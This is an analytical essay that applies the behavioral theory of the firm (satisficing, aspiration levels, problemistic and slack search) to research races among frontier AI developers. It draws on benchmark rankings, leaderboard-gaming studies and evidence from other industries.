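# The behavioral theory of the firm and research competition among AI developers

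## The theory, the developers and the question

The behavioral theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, explains how companies make decisions. According to the theory, a company compares its results with a target, searches for remedies when it falls short, and stops searching when the results are good enough. In standard economics, by contrast, a firm takes whatever course promises the most profit, whether last year went well or badly.

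In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on a leading index of AI capability, three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 3 Pro*, 2025). By early September 2026, Google's best model ranked tenth on that index (Shao, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026), and Google spent the autumn catching up.

The question is whether a developer in that position gambles and, if so, whether it does so for the reasons an optimizing firm would. It could gamble by moving money and staff to projects with a small chance of a large gain, or by cutting its safety margin, meaning the testing, safeguards and time it keeps between a model's capability and its release. The reason matters in practice. If a laggard gambles because the odds favor it, changing the odds or the payoffs (with fines, say) should change its conduct. If it gambles because it has missed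 a target, the choice of target and who publishes the rankings matter too.

### From Simon to Cyert and March

The theory grew out of the work of Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and a 1955 article, "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice", Simon argued that people cannot choose in the way economists had assumed, because they know only some of their options, foresee only some of the consequences, and have little time to calculate. These limits are known as bounded rationality. Someone facing them does better to stop searching at the first option that is good enough than to look for the best one, an approach Simon called satisficing.

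Cyert, an economist, and March, a political scientist, began to apply these ideas to business firms in the early 1950s at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Economists then treated the firm as a single decision maker that wanted profit and knew its costs and markets perfectly. Cyert and March doubted both assumptions. Their firm is a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things, and it typically has goals for production, inventory, sales and market share as well as for profit. It also has to spend money to find the information it needs. They objected too that the textbook firm had no complex organization, control problems or standard procedures, which leaves out most of what managers deal with. *A Behavioral Resource-Based View of the Firm* describes their theory and Edith Penrose's as the two major economics-based theories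 that go inside the "black box" of the firm.

Cyert and March's book has four central ideas. Quasi resolution of conflict means that the members of a firm never fully settle their differences, so each department aims for an acceptable level on its own goal and managers deal with clashes one at a time. Uncertainty avoidance means that firms rely on procedures, contracts and short planning horizons instead of trying to forecast distant events. Problemistic search is set off by a shortfall and begins close to the symptom and to what the firm already does. Organizational learning means that firms use experience to revise their targets, what they pay attention to and where they search.

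These ideas lead to different predictions about a company that has fallen behind. A shortfall should start a search, which suggests a bold move. But a firm that avoids uncertainty and looks for solutions close to what it already does may well respond to a bad year by slightly altering last year's plan. The 1963 book therefore doesn't settle whether a company that has fallen behind will gamble. Later researchers have studied search and learning much more than conflict and uncertainty avoidance. That is unfortunate here, because the tension between speed and safety inside an AI developer is a conflict between goals.

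### What it means to optimize

An optimizing firm lists its options, works out the average profit it can expect from each, and picks the option with the highest figure. Suppose being first to some capability would be worth $10 billion to a developer. Spending $1 billion on research gives it a 30% chance of being first, $2 billion a 50% chance, and $3 billion a 58% chance. The expected profits are $2 billion, $3 billion, and $2.8 billion, so it spends $2 billion. Spending a third billion would raise its chance by eight percentage points, which is worth only $0.8 billion.

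Nothing in this calculation makes the firm cautious. If the long shot has the higher average payoff, an optimizing firm takes it and may lose. The firm can also be wrong about the odds. The calculation doesn't compare the result with a target. Suppose someone now publishes a ranking that places the developer fourth. Its best choice stays at $2 billion unless the ranking changes the prize, for instance by drawing customers away, or gives the firm new information about its chances. A firm whose managers had set a target of ranking in the top three would then have a shortfall and start to search.

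Defenders of the optimizing firm have two replies. The economist Armen Alchian argued that markets keep the firms that make profits and remove those that make losses, so the survivors may look like profit maximizers even if nobody in them ever calculated how to maximize profit. This argument is stronger for an old industry where many firms have already failed than for a young one with a handful of competitors. The other reply is that satisficing is only optimizing with the cost of search included. On this view, a firm stops at "good enough" because searching further would cost more than it could gain. This is hard to refute by logic alone, since an economist can always add another cost, but it can be tested when a target changes while costs, odds and prizes stay the same. AI developers provide some unusually clean examples of changing targets, because outsiders score their performance and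 keep changing the scoring rules.

### Who the developers are and how outsiders rank them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, three American companies compete for the lead: Anthropic with its Claude models, OpenAI with GPT, and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta (Muse) and SpaceX's AI division (Grok) are close enough to lead or place well on individual tests. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM). Several of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

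Every ranking is based on benchmarks, which are standard tests on which AI models receive scores. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, consists of 132 programming tasks in real software projects. Each task tests whether the model can write a change that the project's maintainer would accept, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Each benchmark covers one kind of work, so analysts combine many into an index.

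The index on which Google fell to tenth comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the fifth version on October 27. It is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter of the weight. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58 points, one more than GPT-6 Astra, but that lead depends heavily on the weights. Claude scored higher on FrontierCode (46% to 42%) and on a broad exam called HLE-Diamond (68% to 64%), while GPT-6 Astra scored higher on both science tests (63% to 59% and 72% to 61%). If science had counted for half of the index, OpenAI would probably have been first.

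Epoch AI, a research group, takes a different approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Not every model has taken every test. If model A has taken tests X and Y, and model B has taken Y and Z, their results on Y show how the two models compare, and their other results then show how hard X and Z are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which estimates the capability of all models and the difficulty of all tests together on a single scale. A model earns a higher score by doing well on harder tests. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its staff helped write it, but Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently.

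Arena, a third ranking, shows users answers from two anonymous models instead of setting test questions, and turns their votes for the better answer into an Elo score like those used in chess. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503 for the week of November 16 to 22. If the scores follow the usual Elo formula, a lead of 24 points means winning about 53 votes in 100. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the Artificial Analysis index that same week, with GPT-6.2 Astra second. Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, came third on that index with 61 points, one more than Carbon. Google's managers could therefore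 have cited one published ranking that week that placed their company first and another that placed it third.

Scores and rankings also change even when the models stay the same. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the index in February 2026 with 57 points. In September the same model scored 30 in the comparison that accompanied Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Artificial Analysis had made the index harder in the meantime, so scores from different versions are not comparable. The following figures are all for the same two models within four weeks.

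| Ranking | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Google's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, September 30 | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, October 23 | 166 | 169 | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis, new version, October 27 | 50 | 57 | 7 |

The Epoch scale has different units, so its three points are not directly comparable with the seven. The first and last rows show that Gemini 4 Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra at the end of September and seven points behind it on October 27, mostly because the index's tests had changed. This matters to an optimizing firm only to the extent that the new tests are more informative or customers act on them. For a firm that guides its decisions by its place on the index, the gap was a shortfall, though it lasted only until Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place a day later.

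These numbers do not necessarily measure useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. Epoch also reviews other people's benchmarks. In its October round, it reached a verdict on four and judged three of them flawed. A developer that chases a ranking may therefore be pursuing a goal loosely related to what its customers want.

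### How a research race differs from price competition

AI developers do compete on price. Among the ten highest-scoring models that Artificial Analysis compared in October, the cost of one index task ran from $0.96 to $13.04, and Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at half its standard price. But a high price is easier to correct than a weak model. A company can cut its price the same day, and it knows roughly what the cut will cost. To improve its model, it has to commit computing power and researchers months ahead, without knowing whether the result will be good enough or what its rivals will have released by then.

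Rank also matters more in a research race. Two supermarkets with slightly different prices can share a town for decades, with the more expensive one losing a few customers. In a research race, much of the reward may go to whoever is first, so a close second can be worth far less than first place. How much less depends on what the developers are racing for, which is not settled. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several candidates: artificial general intelligence, AI that improves itself, talent, the best models, or just the models with the best test scores. Either of the first two could act as a finish line if reaching it gave a company a lead that nobody could close. Economists' patent race models, in which firms choose research effort to maximize expected profit from winning a prize, assume a prize of roughly this kind.

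Top test scores are a different sort of prize, because a company can win them one month and lose them the next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index on October 27. A day later Google's model was ahead with 59 points (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and by November 17 Anthropic had regained the lead. A firm that loses first place has another chance within weeks, so it has less reason to make a desperate bet. The pace also varies. In August 2026 Siegler thought the frontier looked almost paused, like a motor race under a caution flag, though the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

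### Evidence from other industries

Almost no published work applies the behavioral theory of the firm directly to AI developers, so much of the argument has to rely on findings from other industries. For example, Greve (2003), in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*, studied how Japanese shipbuilders changed their research spending, innovations and investment in response to their results, and how radio stations changed their formats. He found that organizations that did well quickly cut back on change, while those that did badly increased it only slowly.

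If AI developers behave like that, a leader will make fewer changes soon after it pulls ahead, and a laggard will be slower to try something new than its position would suggest. But AI developers may behave differently. A shipyard is hard to change and its managers do not see new rankings every week, whereas an AI developer can release a new model within weeks of the last one, and its rivals' scores are public on the day of release. Faster feedback might mean a faster response, or managers might equally learn to ignore small drops, knowing that the order will probably change again before they could act. There are also too few frontier developers for the statistical methods that Greve could use on shipyards and radio stations, so the direct evidence about them consists mostly of case histories.

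## Satisficing and the targets developers set

A shortfall is the distance between a result and a target, so using the theory to predict what a developer will do requires knowing that developer's target. AI developers have several to choose from, and the same model can meet one target but miss another.

### Satisficing and optimal search

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes Simon's basic procedure for satisficing. The searcher sets an aspiration level, the lowest performance it counts as success, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. If none does within a fixed period, the searcher changes the level and keeps looking.

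A searcher who stops at a threshold may be optimizing rather than satisficing, since an optimizer also does this when each look takes time or money. Simon derived such a rule in the appendix to his 1955 article, for a person who is selling a house and receives one offer a day. To calculate the best threshold, this seller has to know how likely each size of offer is, today and on every later day. Simon's satisficing seller, who doesn't know these probabilities, starts with a high price in mind and adjusts it as he sees what people offer.

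Suppose a developer is looking for a better training method. Each method it tries turns out to be worth something between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each trial costs k in the same units. Say the best method so far is worth z. Another trial beats it with probability 1 − z, and the average improvement is then half of the remaining distance, (1 − z)/2. The expected gain from one more trial is therefore (1 − z)²/2. Searching pays as long as this gain exceeds k, so the optimal threshold is the value at which the two are equal:

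z = 1 − √(2k)

If a trial costs 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One trial in five beats 0.8, so the search takes five trials on average. A satisficer with a target of 0.6 needs only 2.5. The table compares the two at these values, then with a different trial cost, and then with a different target for the satisficer.

| Situation | Threshold | Average number of trials | Average result minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
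| Optimizer, trial costs 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Satisficer, trial costs 0.02 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Optimizer, trial costs 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Satisficer, trial costs 0.005 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| Satisficer that adopts a rival's 0.85, trial costs 0.02 | 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.79 |

In the first two rows, the satisficer loses little by stopping early. An outsider who saw only the search could not tell that the firm was satisficing, because an optimizing firm whose trials cost 0.08 would use the same threshold of 0.6.

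The optimizer and the satisficer behave differently when conditions change. If cheaper computing cuts the cost of a trial to 0.005, the optimizer raises its threshold to 0.9 and searches twice as long. The satisficer's target moves only with its own experience or its rivals' results, so for the time being it searches no longer than before and keeps the saving. In the last row, costs and odds stay the same and a rival announces a method worth 0.85. An optimizer ignores the news unless it changes the prize or the odds. A satisficer that takes the rival's result as its new target searches longer than is worthwhile.

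Laboratory experiments provide good evidence that people search this way. In an experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin, which Artinger and colleagues review, participants worked out the value of each option from a string of positive and negative numbers. They went through the options one by one and stopped at the first one whose value was above some level. In other experiments, people who could learn from experience came close to the optimal stopping rule, so repetition narrows the gap between satisficers and optimizers. Frontier developers get few repetitions, because the methods, computers and rivals all change between large training runs.

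In one study of online used-car sales, nearly all the dealers started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Prices across the market fit a standard economic model of optimizing sellers quite well, but the model could not predict how an individual dealer changed a price over time. Simon's procedure could predict those changes, and it also explains why two nearly identical cars on the same lot can have different prices if one has been there longer. Similarly, spending across the AI industry might look optimal even if each company follows a target.

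A developer can satisfice and still be well run. Artinger and colleagues argue that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the searcher knows all the options and their odds, but can do better than complicated methods when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. A company trying a new way of training a model is much closer to the second situation.

### Calculating an aspiration level

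Cyert and March assumed that a firm forms its target from its previous target, its latest result and the results of comparable firms. Later researchers usually separate the firm's own record from everybody else's. A historical aspiration is a target formed from the firm's own past results, and a social aspiration is one formed from the results of comparable firms. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Underperformance Duration on Firms’ Responses to Performance Feedback*, combine them as follows:

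A(t) = αHA(t) + (1 − α)SA(t)

HA(t) = βHA(t − 1) + (1 − β)P(t − 1)

Here A is the aspiration level, HA the historical aspiration, SA the social aspiration, P the firm's performance and t the period. The weight α is how much the firm's own past matters compared with its rivals. The weight β is how much of its old historical target the firm keeps when a new result comes in.

The data covered 1,296 listed Chinese manufacturers between 2010 and 2019. Liu and colleagues measured performance by return on assets and set the social aspiration at the average for the other firms in the same industry. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, and kept the ones that best accounted for the firms' research spending, α = 0.2 and β = 0.7. Rivals' performance thus counted four times as much as the firm's own past performance, and each year the historical target moved 30% of the way toward the latest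 result.

Suppose a developer using these weights had a historical target of 50 points on some index, and its last model scored 60. Its new historical target is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 = 53. Its three rivals score 60, 66 and 72, an average of 66, so its overall target is 0.2 × 53 + 0.8 × 66 = 63.4. If its new model scores 64, that is good enough to meet the target and does not trigger a search.

That verdict can change with the weights used. Bromiley and Harris (2014), in *A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations*, report that Greve's estimates also gave rivals a weight of 80% but had the historical target follow the latest result much faster, with β = 0.2. The historical target then becomes 58 and the overall target 64.4, so the same model with the same 64 points falls short. In their own data on American companies, rivals counted for 60% in explaining research spending,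 but for only 10% in explaining either false accounts or disagreement among analysts about a firm's future earnings.

Researchers choose these weights to make the theory fit best, rather than by asking managers what they were aiming for. This makes the theory look more accurate than it is. Bromiley and Harris point out that Cyert and March's formula refers only to time t, so it is also unclear how long a period should be. With β = 0.7, about half of any lasting change in performance has passed into the historical target after two periods. That is two years for a manufacturer with annual accounts, but it could be a few months for an AI developer that judges its performance by model release, in which case a setback would lower its ambitions much sooner.

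### Averaging two targets or switching between them

The averaging formula can set a leader's target well below its current performance. Suppose the rival with 72 points has a historical target of 70. The other three developers, with 60, 64 and 66 points, average 63.3, so the leader's target is 64.7. It could lose seven points and still be satisfied. Bromiley and Harris doubt that a firm with a long record of success would aspire to do worse than it has been doing, and they compared averaging with two alternatives.

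One alternative to averaging the two targets is that firms switch their attention between them. A firm below the industry average aims for the average, and a firm above it aims for 5% more than its own last result. The developer with 64 points is then two points short of its rivals' average, although the averaging formula left it satisfied. The leader with 72 points aims for 75.6, so it has to keep improving. The other alternative is that firms keep both targets and respond to each separately.

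Bromiley and Harris tested which version best accounted for research spending, analysts' disagreement and false accounts at listed American companies. They made 18 comparisons, using two standard measures of fit and three ways of treating extreme values for each outcome. Separate targets fit best in nine, switching in eight and averaging in one. Averaging is closest to Cyert and March's own formula, so the result is some evidence against the theory as they wrote it.

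The evidence is less awkward for research spending alone, which is the behavior closest to a developer's bets. Separate targets fit best in two of the three treatments of the data, with averaging ahead of switching in both. Switching fit best in the third. But Bromiley and Harris concede that the theory has no clear answer when a firm meets one target and misses the other. The developer with 64 points is well above its historical target of 53 but below its rivals' average of 66, so if it responds to each target separately, it is unclear whether it will search.

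### Which rivals a firm compares itself with

Either version requires someone to decide which firms are comparable. Suppose the developer with 64 points compares itself with its best rival instead of the average of all three. With Liu and colleagues' weights, its target is 0.2 × 53 + 0.8 × 72 = 68.2. It now falls 4.2 points short and starts to search, although its model, customers and costs have not changed.

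Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler (2023), in *Self-Assessment versus Self-Improvement Motives*, combined the results of 99 studies to see how much the choice of comparison group matters. A firm that wants an accurate picture of its performance compares itself with similar firms, such as those of the same size or with the same strategy. A firm that wants to improve looks at the top performers. Firms responded differently to their results depending on which group they compared themselves with, and the difference was clearer when performance was above the target than when it was below. So the choice may matter less for a firm that is already a laggard by both comparisons, though it can determine whether a firm counts as a laggard.

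AI developers seem to set their targets by the leading developer's performance rather than the average. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red", a company-wide effort to improve ChatGPT. Fox Business' *OpenAI's Sam Altman issues 'code red' to bolster ChatGPT's quality* links the code red to the release of a Gemini model that had overtaken OpenAI on industry benchmarks. OpenAI was not below the average of frontier developers at the time. If every developer measures itself only against the best of the others, at most one can be ahead of its target at any moment, and the rest are always searching for improvements.

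### Absolute, average and rank targets

*Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when people within one firm share a target, such as when everyone aims for the top. The people could be product managers who each choose a design. There are very many options, each with a random value between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely. A person keeps an option if its last result reached the target and otherwise switches to a random one. At the end of each period, every option has a probability q of getting a new random value, which represents turbulence. The model shows which shared target gives the highest average performance in the long run.

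A target can be an absolute value, a multiple of the group's average, or a rank, expressed as the share of the group that a person wants to beat. The best targets are:

| Kind of target | Best level | At q = 0.04 | At q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 1/(1 + √q) | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Multiple of the average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the group to beat | 1 − 1/(1 + √q) | 0.167 | 0.333 |

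If managers set targets at the right level, every kind of target produces the same average performance, 0.833 in the calmer setting and 0.667 in the more turbulent one. But turbulence affects the right level differently for different kinds of target. An absolute target should be lower in a turbulent setting, because a good option soon loses its value and a long search for one is not worthwhile. A target equal to the average needs no adjustment, because turbulence already lowers the average.

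A rank target should be higher in a turbulent setting. Suppose that 100 people want only to avoid being last. The worst performer searches until somebody else is worst, then that person searches, and the lowest result in the group keeps rising. Denrell and colleagues call this a ratchet. It works well in a calm setting because hardly anyone is searching at a given time, and a person who searches gets a random option worth only 0.5 on average. If q is 0.1, however, about ten people's options change value in each period, and about five of those options end up worth less than 0.5. All five people should search, but only one does because the target is so low.

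These rank targets are much lower than what companies usually say they want. Even at q = 0.25, the group does best when each member tries to beat a third of the others. If everyone insists on being in the top tenth, nine out of ten are searching at any time. Denrell and colleagues' formula then gives an average performance of 0.55 at q = 0.04, which is barely better than choosing at random and far below the 0.833 that is possible.

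The model has to be extended to apply to rival developers. Denrell and colleagues suggest that readers could think of the searchers as firms in an industry. But the best target in the table is best for the group as a whole, and no developer is trying to maximize the combined results of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That target is closer to what a government might want from the industry.

Two of the assumptions also make constant searching look more wasteful than it would be in AI. A searcher in the model gives up its present option and learns nothing from earlier attempts, but a developer can keep selling its current AI model while it trains the next one, using what it has learned. The rule for rank targets reverses for some distributions of results in which a few options are worth far more than all the rest. In those cases, a high rank target can be worthwhile even in a calm setting, because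 a few very valuable finds make up for a lot of failed searching. If AI research is like that, a race in which everyone wants to be first could be less wasteful than one would infer from the figure of 0.55.

### What AI developers aim for

More of OpenAI's targets have leaked than any other developer's. In the code red memo, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM [A]rena", the leaderboard now called Arena. This is a rank target, set at first place. OpenAI also had absolute targets. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT failed to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The company then missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, after Anthropic had gained ground in coding and among business customers. OpenAI could therefore have returned to the top of the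 leaderboard and still missed its sales targets.

Such ambitious figures may not be targets in Cyert and March's sense. *Setting the Bar*, a study of the annual forecasts that companies' managers publish, found that managers aim higher when they are under pressure to attract resources and lower when missing the target would hurt them more. A developer that needs investors to pay for its data centers has a reason to announce numbers it doesn't expect to reach, and missing them need not set off a search. According to Bloomberg, though, OpenAI's misses added to concern inside the company about whether it could support its spending on infrastructure.

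The possible targets also behave differently over time. A developer's own trend, perhaps the most natural target, depends on a measure that stays the same. A company that put scores from two versions of the Artificial Analysis index into the formula for HA could wrongly conclude that its model had become much worse, when only the tests had become harder. Rank on the index is unaffected by a change of scale, but it can shift when the index changes which tests it counts. Revenue is harder to inflate because it requires sales, but it reacts slowly and depends on prices and existing contracts as well as on the quality of the model. A benchmark score is available on the day of release and engineers can work on it directly, so it is a convenient target even for people who know its faults.

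A poor measure may be the one that drives behavior. Bromiley and Harris compared six measures of company performance and expected the crude ones to do badly. Net income, which managers can easily manipulate and which ignores the size of the firm, fit best in 10 of 18 comparisons. Their explanation is that the theory concerns performance as managers see it, and managers see net income all the time in budgets, the press and their own bonuses. By the same reasoning, the best guess about a developer's target is the number its managers hear about most often, even if they don't think it is a good measure.

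This freedom to choose among targets is a weakness of the theory. The developer with 64 points is above its own past performance, slightly below the average rival and far below the best one. A researcher who chooses the target after seeing the developer's response can explain any response. A fair test needs evidence of the target that predates the response, such as a budget or a plan. Altman's memo is rather weak evidence because it was part of the response to Google. The sales targets are better evidence, since OpenAI must have set them before it missed them.

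### Saturated tests and inflated scores

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get almost everything right. If three developers score 96, 97 and 98 on a test with 100 questions, their order is mostly luck, because a model that can answer 97% of such questions would typically score one or two points higher or lower on a different set of 100. A developer that aims for its rivals' average then has little left to do, while one that aims for first place keeps working for an extra point that means almost nothing. Under the switching rule, the leader would aim for 5% more than 98, or 102.9, which no model can score.

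When the organizers replace a saturated test with a harder one, the differences return. Saturation can thus end a search early, and a new test can restart it.

A developer can also reach its target by raising its score without making its model more capable. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of about two million votes on 243 models to examine Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. They found that some companies were testing several unreleased versions of a model on the site under anonymous names and could choose to publish only the best one. They counted 27 such versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

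Testing many versions can raise a developer's top score even if all the versions are equally good. A score based on a limited number of votes contains some luck, and the highest of several scores is likely to be one of the lucky ones. If luck moves scores by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. In the November 2026 ranking described earlier, only 24 points separated the first model from the seventh.

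Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered one model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Their simulations suggest that testing many versions could bring larger gains, but that depends on how much they assume the versions differ. Most of the paper's lead authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

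Arena replied that the two scores for the identical model were within the margin of error. It put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain disappears as new users vote. It also said that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for. The margin of error doesn't answer the complaint, because the advantage comes from choosing the luckier of two scores that differ by chance. The point about new votes is a good one, but 11 points would be nearly half the distance between first and seventh place in that November ranking, and a company gets most of the publicity in the days after a release. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site still allowed companies to test several versions but marked a pretested model's score as preliminary until enough people had voted after the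 release.

More votes cannot remove an advantage that comes from tailoring a model to the voters. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized for human preference and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live voting.

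A pure satisficer would test one version at a time and release the first that reached the target. Meta had 27 versions on the site in a single month and could choose the best, which looks more like maximizing the score. But it may have tested so many at once because votes take time to collect, and a company with a launch date can't wait for each result before starting the next test. The behavioral theory's account of where companies search fits better. Search starts close to the symptom, and if the symptom is a low place on a leaderboard, the closest remedy is a version that the voters like better. An optimizing firm would do the same if customers follow the leaderboard. The two should differ once the company reaches the top, when a satisficer would stop tuning for the voters and an optimizer would continue as long as extra points brought in more than they cost.

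One episode from November 2024 looks a lot like satisficing. An experimental Gemini model took first place on the leaderboard on November 14, and a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced it on November 20. The next day Google retook first place with another experimental model. Singh and colleagues infer that Google must have been testing several versions at once, since nobody develops a new model in a day. If Google held back a better model until it lost first place, first place was its target and it acted only when it fell short. But the dates alone don't show that Google was reacting to OpenAI, and it may have planned to release the second model that week anyway.

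## Search after a shortfall and search from spare resources

A developer with 64 points on an index and a target of 68.2 has a shortfall, which sets off problemistic search in Cyert and March's theory. Cyert and March also described slack search, in which a company experiments because it has resources to spare, even without a shortfall. We would expect companies that are behind to try more new things if shortfalls drive most research, and companies that are ahead to do so if spare resources drive it, since success usually brings in money.

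### The steps of problemistic search

Managers first have to notice the shortfall and accept that it is real. *Unfinished business* (2023), a meta-analysis (a study that pools results from other studies), describes evidence that managers sometimes protect their self-image by interpreting bad results favorably, which makes action seem less necessary. An AI developer can easily do this because most strong models lead on some test.

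The search then begins near the symptom and near existing practice. Suppose the developer with 64 points did worst on the coding tests. Its engineers add coding exercises to the last stage of training and gain 1.5 points. Then they let the model reason longer before it answers, which adds another 1.5. The score is now 67, still 1.2 points short, so the company widens the search and tries a training method it has never used. That adds 2 points, and the company stops searching at 69, although another method might have raised the score to 75.

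When nearby remedies fail, the firm also looks for solutions in what Cyert and March called organizationally vulnerable areas. These are departments with resources to spare, departments with little power, and activities whose contribution to the main goals is hard to calculate. Cyert and March gave research as an example of the last kind. At an AI developer, research is close to the main goal and fairly safe, but work whose benefits are harder to measure could be vulnerable.

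*Signposts for problemistic search* (Zeijen et al., 2025) describes the survival point as a second reference point besides the aspiration level. Below the survival point, the firm's existence is in danger and its behavior may change.

An optimizing firm would also try easy fixes first, so starting the search close to current practice is weak evidence for the theory. Stopping once the score passes 68.2 is better evidence, because an optimizer would not stop for that reason alone.

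Some evidence also suggests that search does not always start close to existing practice. In *(In)consistent performance feedback and the locus of search*, Keil and colleagues (2023) followed pharmaceutical companies around the world. When a company fell below its target on a primary goal, it became more likely to search far from its existing practice, in unfamiliar technologies and outside its own organization. The companies may have already tried the nearby remedies, or they may have skipped them because the goal was important. Because a frontier developer's position depends so heavily on the quality of its best model, the finding gives reason to expect bolder searches than Cyert and March's rules suggest.

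### Slack and what firms do with it

Slack consists of resources beyond what a firm needs to maintain its current operations. *Problematic search, slack search and institutional logic in corporate R&D strategy* (Lu and Fang, 2013) distinguishes two kinds. Unabsorbed slack is uncommitted and easy to move, such as cash and reserve funds. Absorbed slack is already part of the firm's operations, such as excess staff, overheads or underused machines, and takes time and effort to recover. For an AI developer, cash and idle chips would be unabsorbed slack, while surplus staff on a research team or computing capacity tied up in a low-priority project would be absorbed slack.

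Slack search happens because managers control projects less tightly when the firm has money to spare. They can then approve projects that mainly interest the people who propose them, rather than only those expected to produce a result somebody needs, and a failure does little damage. Spare resources also ease conflicts, since two departments that want different projects can both have them.

Economists who work on agency theory, which concerns managers who pursue their own interests at the owners' expense, object that managers spend slack on empire-building and poor research as readily as on useful experiments. Lu and Fang describe one survey of managers at two multinational companies, which found that innovation first rose with slack and then fell. If slack has both effects, an abundant budget could produce less innovation than a moderate one.

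Slack search is harder than problemistic search to distinguish from optimizing. Outside money often costs more than a firm's own, so an optimizing firm would also do more research when it had more cash. Spare cash should make no difference in a textbook market, where a firm can always borrow for a good project. To show slack search in Cyert and March's sense, a researcher would need to find that the extra cash went to projects the firm would have rejected under its usual standard.

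The two kinds of search may also lead to different results. A firm can explore, by acquiring new capabilities, or exploit, by improving the ones it has. Greve (2007) argued in *Exploration and exploitation in product innovation* that a shortfall and spare resources affect exploration and exploitation differently, because exploration is riskier and less routine. The difference would matter in AI, where a company under pressure can raise a score by refining its current model and postpone a new design.

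### Developing an innovation and launching it

Much of the later work builds on Greve (2003), *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, a study of Japanese shipbuilders. Greve split innovation into two decisions. A firm first decides how much to spend on research and development (R&D), and either a shortfall or spare resources can raise the amount. It then decides whether to launch what the research has produced. A shortfall also affects this decision by making managers more willing to take a risk, but spare resources do not have this effect in his model.

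The data consisted of 185 observations from 1971 to 1996, about seven a year. Greve's main measures were R&D intensity, meaning research spending relative to the size of the business, and the number of innovations that firms launched. As he had predicted, high performance reduced both, and high slack raised R&D intensity. The detailed results, as Lu and Fang summarize them, are less favorable to the theory: performance below the target had no significant effect on research spending, only absorbed slack raised it, and high performance reduced innovation more than low performance increased it. The study therefore gives good support to the idea that successful firms do less research and launch fewer innovations, but little support to the idea that firms in trouble spend more on research. Later papers sometimes miss this distinction. *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts and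 analyst coverage on firm R&D intensity* (Gentry, 2012), for example, lists Greve's study among those that found both effects.

Greve's distinction corresponds to the one between training a model and releasing it. Suppose a developer finishes ten candidate systems a year and releases half of them. Spare computing capacity lets it finish twelve. If it still releases half, it releases six and holds back six. Suppose instead that it has fallen short of its target. It finishes eleven and releases eight, because its managers are more willing to take risks. It finishes one fewer system than it would with spare capacity but releases two more, leaving only three unreleased.

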